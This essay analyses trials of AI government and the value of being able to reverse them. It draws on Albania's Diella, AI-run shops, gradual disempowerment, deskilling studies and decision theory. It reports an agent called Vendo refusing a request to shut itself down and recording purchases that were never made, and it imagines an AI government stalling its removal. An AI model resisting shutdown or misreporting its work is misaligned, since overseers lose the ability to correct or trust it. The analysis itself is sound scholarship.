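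Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, calls the announcement political communication bordering on public relations, and understands that the state will buy a different AI system for procurement. Rama has since said that Albania is ready to start building its new electronic procurement system, and that Diella will oversee tasks such as drafting technical specifications and evaluating bids. But the government's Media and Information Agency, in its announcement of the plan, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, also promises that humans will still make the decisions. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister says the target is to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year.

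Albanians have therefore learned almost nothing from Diella about life under an AI minister. Even if the software did choose the winning bids, they might learn more about the people behind it than about AI rule. Kayser-Bril warns that officials could tamper with the code or the training data to favor certain companies, and that this would stay hidden if nobody could audit the AI. A trial of AI rule with that flaw would partly test whoever controlled the AI.

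AI has had more actual authority in two small businesses set up by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup. At Andon Market, a shop in the city, an AI agent called Luna found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them, according to the trade site Blooloop. Luna also hired two full-time workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. The company says that "for now" nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

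In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager running on Anthropic's Claude, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the dismissal as an early glimpse of what an AI boss could be like.

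Evidence about how this feels to employees is mixed. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports losses but satisfied staff. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a summary of Perrigo's article, puts the losses at almost $40,000 in five months and quotes a less satisfied worker, Felix Carson, who finds the arrangement sickening but needs the job. Carson has a legal right to quit, but his case shows that such a right may not make people feel free.

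Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put it under an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona handles hiring and stock, and human baristas make the coffee. By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

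Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, co-founder and chief executive of Andon Labs, told a Fortune conference that the company's agents do best in simple businesses such as vending machines. Another of its agents, Vendo, bought supplies for the same conference and struggled with dozens of simultaneous requests. It recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before. When a journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and return control to a human, it refused. The refusal is weak evidence about whether Andon Labs could have switched it off, because the journalist was a customer testing the system, and Vendo had also rightly rejected a forged letter of authorisation.

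These businesses provide evidence about memory, workload and profit, but as trials of AI rule they have an *s* close to zero. Customers can buy coffee elsewhere, employees can resign, and the agents have no power to tax or arrest anyone. The models will also be out of date long before a country could hold the referendum. A more informative trial would give an AI real powers over a whole population for many years, but by the end the people who used to exercise those powers might have retired or forgotten how.

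## Could people still turn back, and would they want to?

A country that learns during a trial that its AI government is bad benefits from knowing this only if it then removes the AI. Enough people have to want the removal, and it has to work. Let *r* be the chance that removal works, and *q* the chance that people living under a bad AI no longer want to remove it. The trial was worth 8 in the example only because we assumed that *r* was 1 and *q* was 0.

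As Chin and colleagues define control, people must be able to reset their goals and must have a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. A population that has come to like a bad AI has therefore lost control in a different way from one that wants the AI gone but can't get rid of it. The first no longer has the goal of removing the AI, while the second fails when it tries to intervene.

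### The Monday after the vote

Suppose a trial has run for twenty years and voters have chosen to end it. People now have to collect taxes, but the AI has assessed every return since the finance ministry's junior staff were children. The ministry may have full legal authority to take over but no staff who have ever drawn up a budget. The college that trained police commanders closed in the sixth year because it had no students. A retired tax inspector may still know how to spot a false invoice, but she can't do much without an office, colleagues and records that people can read.

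Money and defence could make it harder to turn back. If most of the country's income comes from businesses that AI systems run, a change of government might interrupt that income. If AI also commands the armed forces, dismissing it leaves the country exposed while new officers train. Voters who would gladly dismiss it in peacetime might not dare to during a border dispute.

The AI might also resist, and could do so without force by handing over records slowly or warning that the transition was too dangerous. A company that owned the AI and earned fees from governing would have its own reasons to object, and good lawyers to argue its case.

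Besides voting, people can put pressure on a government by striking, refusing to pay taxes or, if they are soldiers, refusing to shoot. These methods work because governments need people's labour and money. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could slowly remove this need, a process they called gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, explains that Kulveit and colleagues were contrasting this process with the sudden loss of control in earlier accounts of AI catastrophe.

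Ordinary incentives drive the process. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have. As wages shrink, the state gets less of its revenue from workers and more from AI-run businesses, so it has more reason to favor those businesses over workers. People with less income then find it harder to win laws that protect them. In Chin and colleagues' summary, the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human preferences, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

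This argument assumes that AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, including soldier and civil servant, and that competition stops anyone from holding back. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while data centres still needed human electricians, the electricians would keep some bargaining power. But a trial of AI rule would deliberately bring about part of the process by first giving AI the tax office, the police and the army. So *r* could fall throughout the trial even if the AI broke no rules.

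### Counting who can still decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, have tried to make this kind of loss measurable. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a question if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten.

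Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency, and the council can illustrate each:

- In human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold deciding roles. If the council abolishes two seats and leaves the work to software, only three people still have a vote, and any two of them can decide.

- In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain deciding power. If they take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one is entirely human. If they take a third seat, the people can't pass anything without an AI's vote, and the AIs can pass whatever they like.

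- In AI agenda control, AI shapes which options people see. All five councillors may be human, but if an AI picks two plans out of twenty for them to vote on, it has already rejected the other eighteen.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. Their main mathematical result is that the erosion has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A human dictator would fit that description too, so an analyst also has to check who is in the coalition.

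Permanent AI rule in the referendum would not reach the end state, because parliament would keep some powers. In a trial, voters would also keep the power to decide whether the AI continues to govern. Here, *r* is the chance that a majority of voters can still decide this in practice when it tries to.

The model can't supply a value for *r*. It gives people something to count, but it doesn't estimate how fast a real country would move towards the end state or how likely it is to get there. Counting is also difficult when formal and real power differ. For example, a minister who signs every budget the AI drafts is formally a member of the deciding group but may have little real power. In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations. That would help, though a low rate could also mean that the recommendations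 are good.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to return from the end state. The AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. He also says that AI has so far increased his own agency in many ways, since he can now write apps and build simulations.

### Doctors without their AI

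The best-known evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight suspicious growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

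Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

It isn't clear that AI caused this. The researchers compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed, and the later patients were slightly younger. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the effect, but it can't rule out causes that nobody recorded. The doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most for preventing cancer, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025),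 also advised caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

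| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. The trial could have missed a small effect, partly because some inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' findings may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

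Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after the introduction of AI and also found no decline in their unaided detection. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

Another objection is that doctors may have good reasons for letting one skill decline. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who can rely on AI to flag growths may focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when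 the AI is unavailable or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their Polish study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and medical reasoning, cites only the Polish study as direct evidence that doctors lose skill at working without AI, and says that such evidence can't show how large or lasting the effect is. Overall, the evidence from colonoscopy only weakly supports the fear that people forget how to work without AI.

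The Polish study also involved a much smaller loss of practice than an AI government might cause. In the study's later period, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Officials under an AI government might do none of their old work for twenty years. Many would retire, and their successors would never have learned how to draft a budget.

Government also depends on knowledge that people share. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose members need both general knowledge, which they build up together, and knowledge of their own circumstances. Good advice from AI gives people less reason to learn for themselves, and their learning maintains the general knowledge. According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but very accurate AI does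 more harm than good. The model also has a tipping point in the stock of general knowledge. If the model is right, an AI that governs well at first could damage *r* more than a mediocre one would, because people would have less reason to keep practising.

History is more encouraging. Estonia regained its independence in 1991, after more than four decades of continuous Soviet rule, and introduced its own currency the next year. But Estonians had worked as teachers, police officers and administrators throughout, and the Soviet Union was collapsing. Estonia is better evidence about *q*, since people who had lived for decades under a government they couldn't remove still wanted it gone.

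### Programmers who would rather not

A person can still be able to work without AI but no longer want to. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, encountered this when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source programmers. In an experiment that began in August 2025, programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. It collected data from 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks.

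But an increasing share of programmers said that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared the old way of working to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

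METR paid less than the $150 an hour it had offered in an earlier experiment. It thinks this contributed to developers' reluctance to work without AI, but attributes most of that reluctance to higher expectations of AI. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and there is no sign that they had forgotten how to program, but they found it unpleasant to go back.

Only a few slow afternoons were at stake, so the case provides little direct evidence about a vote on who commands the army. It does suggest that people can become unwilling to give up an AI long before they become unable to. But it doesn't show that their unwillingness was a mistake, and *q* counts only people who want to stay with a bad AI. In the earlier experiment, AI made programmers about 19% slower, although Fortune reports that they had expected it to make them faster, so their enthusiasm was poor evidence that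 the tools worked.

In the later experiment, METR estimated that programmers who had also taken part in the first were 18% faster with AI. The confidence interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower, and METR considers the data unreliable because so many enthusiasts stayed away. It still thinks AI had probably begun to speed programmers up, so those who refused to work without it may have been right.

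Self-reports alone would not have settled this. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that workers typically thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how much such estimates had differed from measurements in the past.

### Happy vampires

Suppose that, after twenty years, most citizens say they are glad to be ruled by AI. Paul gives an argument for doubting that this shows the country chose well in her reply to the psychologist Paul Bloom, who wrote a dialogue with a vampire.

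Paul accepts that the testimony of contented vampires may be a good guide to how a person would feel after the bite. But if becoming a vampire is what makes people happy to be vampires, she argues, nobody has an independent way to evaluate whether it was right for them. She compares it to a frontal lobotomy. Even if everyone who has had one seems content, and experts correctly predict that the next patient will be too, that is not a good reason to have one. The vampires' testimony applies to the vampire a person would become, and doesn't necessarily give the human who is choosing any reason to want that life.

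Approval of an AI government could have the same flaw. People who have had no say over the police for twenty years might stop expecting one and then report that nothing is missing. Boudreaux warns in the RAND interview that losing agency to AI might feel like "a convenience, a relief".

The opposing view is that people who want to stay under AI control have learned something. A man who gives up drinking also judges sobriety by standards that sobriety helped to produce, and we don't dismiss his satisfaction for that reason. So approval isn't mistaken merely because the change produced it. A lobotomy is a special case because it damages the brain the patient judges with. Living under an AI government needn't do that, and citizens might discover that they had overrated elections or underrated efficient public services.

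Paul gives this view some support in the same reply. She tells the philosopher Jenann Ismael that people should give more credence to those who have had experiences they themselves can't imagine, and that failing to do so can be a form of injustice. This is consistent with the vampire argument, because someone can be an authority on what a life is like without being an authority on whether another person should want it. But a critic who has never lived under AI rule can't use the example of lobotomies to dismiss the people who have.

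Their approval is stronger evidence that the AI is good when *q* is lower. Suppose people under a good AI always want to keep it. Then, if people want to keep their AI, the chance that it is good is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*q*), the same formula as for an AI that governed well during a trial, with *q* in place of *g*. If *q* is 0.1, their wish to keep it raises the chance from 0.6 to about 0.94, so they have probably learned something true. If *q* is 1, the chance stays at 0.6, because people would be just as content with a bad AI. Paul's lobotomy example is like this, since she supposes everyone is content afterwards.

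People could look for several signs of a high *q*. If the AI began to take twice as long over appeals against arrest and approval didn't move, approval would not reflect how well people were governed. It would be a similar warning if people in some regions were wrongly arrested three times as often as people elsewhere but were just as happy. It would also be a sign if contented citizens could no longer explain the case for leaving, or if they explained their contentment only by saying that they couldn't imagine living any other way, rather than by giving reasons an outsider could check, such as fewer bribes.

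People who have moved between AI rule and self-government would be useful witnesses because, unlike vampires, they can go back. If most of them still preferred AI rule after five years away, their preference would be harder to explain as habit. They would be an unusual group, though, and their years away would have changed them too.

None of these tests can settle a disagreement about values. In the example, a bad AI scores −10 by the standards voters have before the trial. Suppose citizens who have lived under it know all the facts and score it at +10 because they no longer care about self-government. If a voter gives the old and new preferences equal weight, as Pettigrew's approach would allow, the scores average to zero and the country loses nothing by staying. On Paul's view, a voter may rationally refuse to become someone with the new preferences, and can count staying as a loss. The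 calculations below use the old standards.

### What a doubtful exit is worth

The trial is better than permanent delegation only when AI rule is bad, the trial reveals this (with probability *s*), people still want to leave and the reversal works. The chance of a bad AI is 0.4, and leaving one avoids a loss of 10. If the parts are independent, the trial's lead over permanent delegation is

0.4 × 10 × *s* × *r* × (1 − *q*) = 4 × *s* × *r* × (1 − *q*)

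When *s* and *r* are 1 and *q* is 0, the lead is the original 4. When all three are 0.5, it is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. These values are moderate, but together they remove seven eighths of the exit's value. If AI rule would last ten periods, the same values reduce the lead from 36 to 4.5, which is still more than the expected value of two periods of AI rule.

If *r* is 0 or *q* is 1, the lead is zero and the trial is the same as permanent delegation, regardless of how the ballot paper described it.

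A weak exit can also make waiting better than the trial. With a perfect exit, the trial is worth 8 and waiting at most 6. When all three values are 0.5, the trial is worth only 4.5, so waiting is better if it has more than a 62.5% chance of revealing the truth.

The change is larger for a country that expects AI rule to be bad. When the chance of good AI rule was 0.4, a trial was still worth 2, because people could stop. If *r* and *q* are both 0.5, the trial is worth −2.5 even if it is certain to reveal the truth, so the country should not start it. The trial is better than no AI rule only if *r* × (1 − *q*) is above two thirds.

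These figures assume that a failed attempt to remove the AI costs nothing. If *r* is 0.5 and a failed attempt would bring a crackdown that costs another 10, trying has an expected gain of

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0

People might reasonably decide not to try to take back control, and if the crackdown after a failed attempt would be any worse, they shouldn't try. The way back could then have no value, even though an attempt would succeed half the time.

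The three values are also unlikely to be independent, because all of them change with the length of the trial. A longer trial allows more time for a bad AI's faults to show, but also more time for people to forget how to govern and to stop wanting to. Suppose, as before, that a bad AI takes 20 years on average to show its faults, and that the chance that people both can and want to leave starts at 100% and halves about every 14 years. Both rates are invented, and the payoffs come from the two-period example.

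| Length of trial | Chance of exposing a bad AI | Chance that people can and want to leave | Lead over permanent delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22% | 78% | 0.7 |
| 14 years | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 30 years | 78% | 22% | 0.7 |
| 50 years | 92% | 8% | 0.3 |

The best trial in this example lasts about 14 years, and even that keeps only a quarter of the original lead. Slower erosion would allow a longer and more valuable trial. If the chance that people can and want to leave halved only every 55 years or so, the best trial would last about 32 years and the lead would be about 2.1. After 50 years at the faster rate, people would almost certainly know if their AI was bad, but they would have only an 8% chance of being both able and willing to remove it. By then the country would have something close to permanent AI rule, although its voters had approved only a trial.

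## Can a way back be valued when the outcomes cannot be imagined?

Every calculation about the referendum has assumed a gain or loss of 10 per period, with chances of 0.6 and 0.4. None of these figures comes from evidence. Paul could object that voters have nothing to replace them with, because people can't put a value on a life they can't imagine. Pricing an option requires a value and a probability for each possible outcome. If voters can't supply the values, it is hard to see what a lead of 4 for the revocable trial could mean.

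Some of the results don't depend on the figures. Suppose AI rule brings a gain of *G* per period with probability *p*, and otherwise a loss of *H*. A trial that reveals the truth, and that people can end without loss, has the same first period as permanent delegation. In the second period people avoid the loss, so the trial leads by

(1 − *p*) × *H*

which is positive as long as AI rule might be bad. The advice about waiting is more fragile. If bad AI rule cost 5 per period instead of 10, delegating permanently at once would be worth 8 and waiting would still be worth 6, so the country should no longer wait. The trial would be worth 10.

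But this more general version still has only two outcomes, and it assumes that somebody could assign numbers to *G* and *H*. Bykvist points out that standard decision theory also assumes that choosers know every possible state of the world, every action open to them and every consequence, and are unsure only which state is the actual one. Voters in the referendum know much less than that, because AI rule might turn out to be good or bad in a way that nobody has thought of.

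### An outcome nobody can describe

In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) accept Paul's view that what parenthood feels like matters to some people's decision about having children, and that only parents can know what it feels like. But they deny that this makes a rational decision impossible.

On their account, people who face a transformative choice expect awareness growth, which means learning of possible outcomes they could not previously conceive of, as opposed to learning which known outcome is true. Someone betting on a horse race doesn't know which horse will win but knows which horses are running, whereas a prospective parent doesn't know all the possible outcomes of having a child.

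Awareness can grow in two ways. In expansion, a person discovers a new possibility for a factor they had already considered. A new parent who expected to be tired might discover a kind of tiredness that still lets them function fairly well. In refinement, a person discovers that a factor they had not considered matters. The parent might discover how much their enjoyment of company depends on whether their child is sociable.

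Steele and Stefánsson argue for this account mainly by elimination. Not knowing which outcome will happen is the ordinary situation that decision theory was designed for. Being unable to give precise probabilities is less ordinary, but they don't think it is strange enough to explain Paul's cases either. They admit that awareness can grow about things other than feelings, since any new course of action can have consequences nobody thought of. That makes their account more useful for AI rule, which could surprise people through its effects on the courts as well as through what it is like to live under.

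They add an extra column to the usual decision table, headed with two question marks, for whatever the chooser has failed to think of. They call it a subjective catch-all. Suppose a voter gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2 and reduces the other two chances in proportion:

| | AI rule is good | AI rule is bad | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Value of AI rule per period | 10 | −10 | *u* |
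| Value of self-government per period | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AI rule is now worth 4.8 − 3.2 + 0.2*u*, or 1.6 + 0.2*u*, in each period. This is positive if *u* is above −8. So a voter who would choose permanent AI rule when considering only the first two columns, but on reflection would rather never have it, must have a *u* below −8.

This way of finding *u* works backwards from a preference the voter already has. Paul is interested in people who are still making up their minds and want to know which value they should use. Steele and Stefánsson accept that they owe such people a procedure. They suggest that the voter ask how someone exactly like them, except more aware, would judge the outcome, and then defer to that person. They call the principle behind this Awareness Reflection:

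*v*(*f*(*E*) | *v*⁺) = *v*⁺(*f*(*E*))

Here *f*(*E*) is the outcome of option *f* in event *E*, *v* is the person's current valuation and *v*⁺ is a valuation they might have once their awareness has grown. If they knew that they would come to hold *v*⁺, they should adopt its verdict on the outcome now. Usually they don't know, so they average over the candidates:

*v*(*f*(*E*)) = Σ P(*v*ᵢ⁺) × *v*ᵢ⁺(*f*(*E*))

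Suppose the voter thinks their more aware self is equally likely to rate the surprise at +5 or at −25. The average is −10, so AI rule is worth −0.4 per period, and permanent delegation is worth −0.8 over the two periods. In a trial, people would keep the AI for the second period only if it was good or the surprise was pleasant, so that period is worth 0.48 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.3. Adding the first period's −0.4 makes the trial worth 4.9, which is 5.7 more than permanent delegation.

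The lead was 4 before the voter allowed for surprises. It would have been only 5.2 if they had entered the surprise as a flat −10, because that figure leaves out the chance of a pleasant surprise that they would want to keep. A voter needs only the average value of the unknown outcome to value permanent AI rule, but to value the exit they also need some idea of how widely that value could vary.

### What the method assumes

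The averaging formula is valid only under fairly strict conditions:

- The person is sure that their awareness will grow and that nothing else about them will change.
- They expect to give each event the same probability as before, including the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson have a more general principle for cases where the probabilities change too.
- They can compare their present and future valuations on one scale, so that a 5 means the same in both.
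- They don't mind which of the possible valuations they end up with.

Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that Awareness Reflection may rarely be applicable. The first condition is the hardest for AI rule to meet, since twenty years under an AI government would probably change what people care about as well as what they know. They answer that a voter should defer only to possible future selves who are more enlightened, and that anyone must have at least a little confidence that such a self is possible. But the voter then needs a standard for who counts as enlightened. A citizen who no longer misses elections will look wiser to some voters and diminished to others. The method seems better suited to identifying what a voter has overlooked than to deciding what kind of person they should become.

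Voters also need a basis for the values +5 and −25. Bykvist points out that a person can have reasonable beliefs about how much they would enjoy being a vampire without knowing what it is like, but they need evidence about how they are likely to respond. Nobody has lived under AI rule yet, so voters can't ask people like themselves. They would have to rely on Steele and Stefánsson's other source of evidence, how surprises turned out in similar decisions.

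The economists Grant and Quiggin have formalized this kind of reasoning. People can look at how often they were surprised before, and at what others around them fail to notice, and infer that they are probably missing something now. For environmental interventions, Grant and Quiggin suggest a rule close to Murphy's law, which assumes that surprises are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer narrower comparisons. For example, someone changing career might conclude from past cases that surprises are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad.

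It is unclear which past cases resemble a vote for AI government. A voter who compares it to the introduction of electricity will expect pleasant surprises, and one who compares it to a military coup will expect terrible ones. Both can check how much the comparison matters. With the probabilities in the table, permanent AI rule is better than never having it only if the average surprise, *u*, is above −8. Even if every surprise were bad, a trial would be worth 6.4 + 0.2*u*, which is positive as long as *u* is above −32. A voter can be very unsure about *u* and still know whether it is above −32. However, this value for the trial assumes that the exit works whatever the surprise is, and the surprise could be that the exit fails.

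A voter could instead value the catch-all according to their general attitude to the unknown, so someone who loves surprises would value it highly. Steele and Stefánsson think Paul's remarks on revelatory value point this way, and they regard the approach as very much a last resort. It treats everything the catch-all might contain as merely the chooser's surprise at their own reactions. A curious voter who did this would give an unforeseen cure for loneliness the same value as an unforeseen kind of secret police.

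Paul doesn't reject formal methods altogether. In *Real World Problems*, Paul and Quiggin (2018) look for norms that real people can follow when they have an incomplete grasp of the facts and a limited ability to deliberate. They approach decisions from the chooser's point of view because that is where these limits appear. Rules for a fully informed reasoner are of little use to a voter who knows that their table has columns missing. *Epistemically feasible choice*, a University of Queensland research project involving both of them, applies this concern to governments as well as individuals. Its examples range from marriage to complex environmental problems, and it aims to develop a formal decision theory that includes resilience and sustainability as well as transformative experience.

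Even a table with a catch-all may be too simple. The economist Hammond (2026) studies decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can model accurately in full detail. He considers this a more severe limitation than unawareness. For example, an AI government might make possible a form of shared rule that nobody has yet proposed. The table would then need a new row for that option, as well as new columns.

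### Choosing a menu

One argument for keeping the exit doesn't require anyone to imagine the outcomes. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies how people choose between sets of options when they will later pick one option from the set they chose. Suppose someone booking dinner for next week can choose a restaurant that serves only fish, one that serves only steak, or one that serves both. They have no reason to prefer the third restaurant to the first if they are certain to want fish, but they may prefer it to either of the others if they don't know what they will feel like eating.

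Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, people who like flexibility in this way choose as if they were "uncertain about future tastes". They value a set *A* as follows:

*V*(*A*) = Σ max *U*(*x*, *t*)

Each *t* is a taste the person might turn out to have, and *U*(*x*, *t*) is how much option *x* is worth to them if they have that taste. For each taste, they find the best option in the set, then add up the values of those options.

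Permanent delegation leaves the country with a set containing only AI rule. After a trial, the set contains AI rule and self-government. Suppose voters think they might end up with either of two tastes:

| | Only AI rule | Only self-government | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Taste 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Value of the set | 3 | 3 | 5 |

AI rule and self-government are equally valuable when each is the only option. Having both options is still better than having only one, because people who prefer AI rule would keep the AI and people who prefer self-government would dismiss it.

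Adding options to a set never makes it worse in this model. If set *B* contains everything in set *A*, a person with any given taste can find something in *B* at least as good as the best thing in *A*. Since this is true for every taste, it is true of the total, so *V*(*B*) ≥ *V*(*A*). *B* is strictly better if at least one possible taste would favor something in *B* over everything in *A*.

For the referendum, this means only that people might one day want to dismiss the AI. A voter can believe that without any idea of what AI rule is like, just as a guest who doesn't know who will be at a party can think they might want to leave early. A trial and permanent delegation have the same first period, but after a trial voters can still dismiss the AI. If they cost the same, the trial is therefore at least as good, and it is better for anyone who thinks they might want to get out. This comparison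 uses no invented numbers, so the complaint about them does not apply to the choice between these two.

A country can't use this argument to decide whether to begin a trial. People who wait will have both options in the next period, just as they would after a trial, so the two choices differ only in the first period. They can't judge that difference without some estimate of what AI rule would be like.

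Kreps (1992), in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, extended the idea to people who know they can't foresee everything. A survey by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, quotes his test for recognising such people, which is to ask a person "how much flexibility he wishes to preserve in the future". Someone who thought they had foreseen every possibility could decide today what to do in each case, and would lose nothing by being bound to those decisions.

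The amendment could include a list of this kind, removing the AI automatically if, for example, wrongful arrests doubled or the country defaulted on its debt. That would satisfy voters who thought the list complete. Voters who suspect that the best reason to dismiss the AI is one nobody has thought of would want a general power to dismiss it. Dekel and colleagues note that drafters leave constitutions vague on purpose, so that people can adapt them as circumstances arise. They also say that short contracts have an important advantage because people foresee the near future better than the distant future. This is a reason to prefer a ten-year term for an AI government to a hundred-year one.

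### How large a preference, and whose

Kreps's argument shows that keeping a second option adds value, but not how much. Suppose the first taste valued AI rule at 100 and self-government at 0, and the second taste did the reverse. Each option alone would be worth 100, and both together 200. The voter would rank the three sets as before, but the second option would now add 100 instead of 2. So a voter's preference for keeping the exit doesn't settle whether they should accept slightly higher taxes to keep it, or ruinous ones.

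One problem is that a strong but unlikely taste can add as much to the total as a mild but likely one. A 50% chance of gaining 4 from the exit adds 2, as does a 10% chance of gaining 20. Dekel and colleagues therefore conclude that the model contains no meaningful probabilities, and they show that quite different lists of tastes can explain the same choices.

Economists have since narrowed this down by observing more kinds of choice. In *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space*, the same three economists enrich the options people choose from, which lets them identify a single set of future tastes. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) separates outside events, which have probabilities of their own, from the tastes a person expects to have in each event. An economist could use such methods to work out how much a voter already values the exit, but they are less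 help to a voter who is trying to decide how much to value it.

Some voters may be certain they will never want self-government back. Kreps's formula gives them no reason to keep the exit, since none of the future tastes they consider possible would lead them to use it. But they could be wrong, and *Preference for flexibility and random choice* (2013) covers people who completely overlook tastes they turn out to have when they choose.

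The argument also needs AI rule to be the same in both sets of options. If an AI would carry out forty-year plans only when nobody could dismiss it, or if a curious voter wants to know what having no exit is like, then permanent AI rule is not among the options a trial leaves open. The larger set then no longer contains the smaller one, and the voter has to go back to estimating values.

Finally, the formula measures the value of a set of options by whatever tastes a person may have when they choose, which people don't always want. A smoker who throws away a packet of cigarettes prefers a smaller set, because they don't trust themselves to choose well at midnight. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* allows for people who prefer commitment in some circumstances. A supporter of permanent AI rule might likewise fear that a frightened public would remove a good AI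 after one bad winter.

The original figures show how strong this fear would have to be. Let *x* be the chance that people would wrongly dismiss a good AI, and assume that they would always dismiss a bad one. In the second period, the exit prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and forfeits an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 × *x* = 6*x*, so it does more harm than good only if *x* is above two thirds. Voters with a milder distrust of the future public could keep the power to dismiss the AI but make dismissal slower, for instance by requiring two votes a year apart.

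## What does it cost to keep the option open?

Two votes a year apart would protect a good AI from a frightened public, but they would also leave a country under a bad one for at least another year. Other ways of keeping options open have drawbacks too. People who wait before trying AI rule go without whatever good it would do. People who try it but keep the power to dismiss it have to maintain officials, training and records that they may never need. In the referendum example so far, the country loses only 2 by waiting and nothing through upkeep.

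### People who can't wait

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. If he is right, millions more people would die if it were delayed by even a few months. A delay would also keep many people poor for longer.

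Some people who want AI to develop more slowly feel the harm of delay themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for slower progress but also recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

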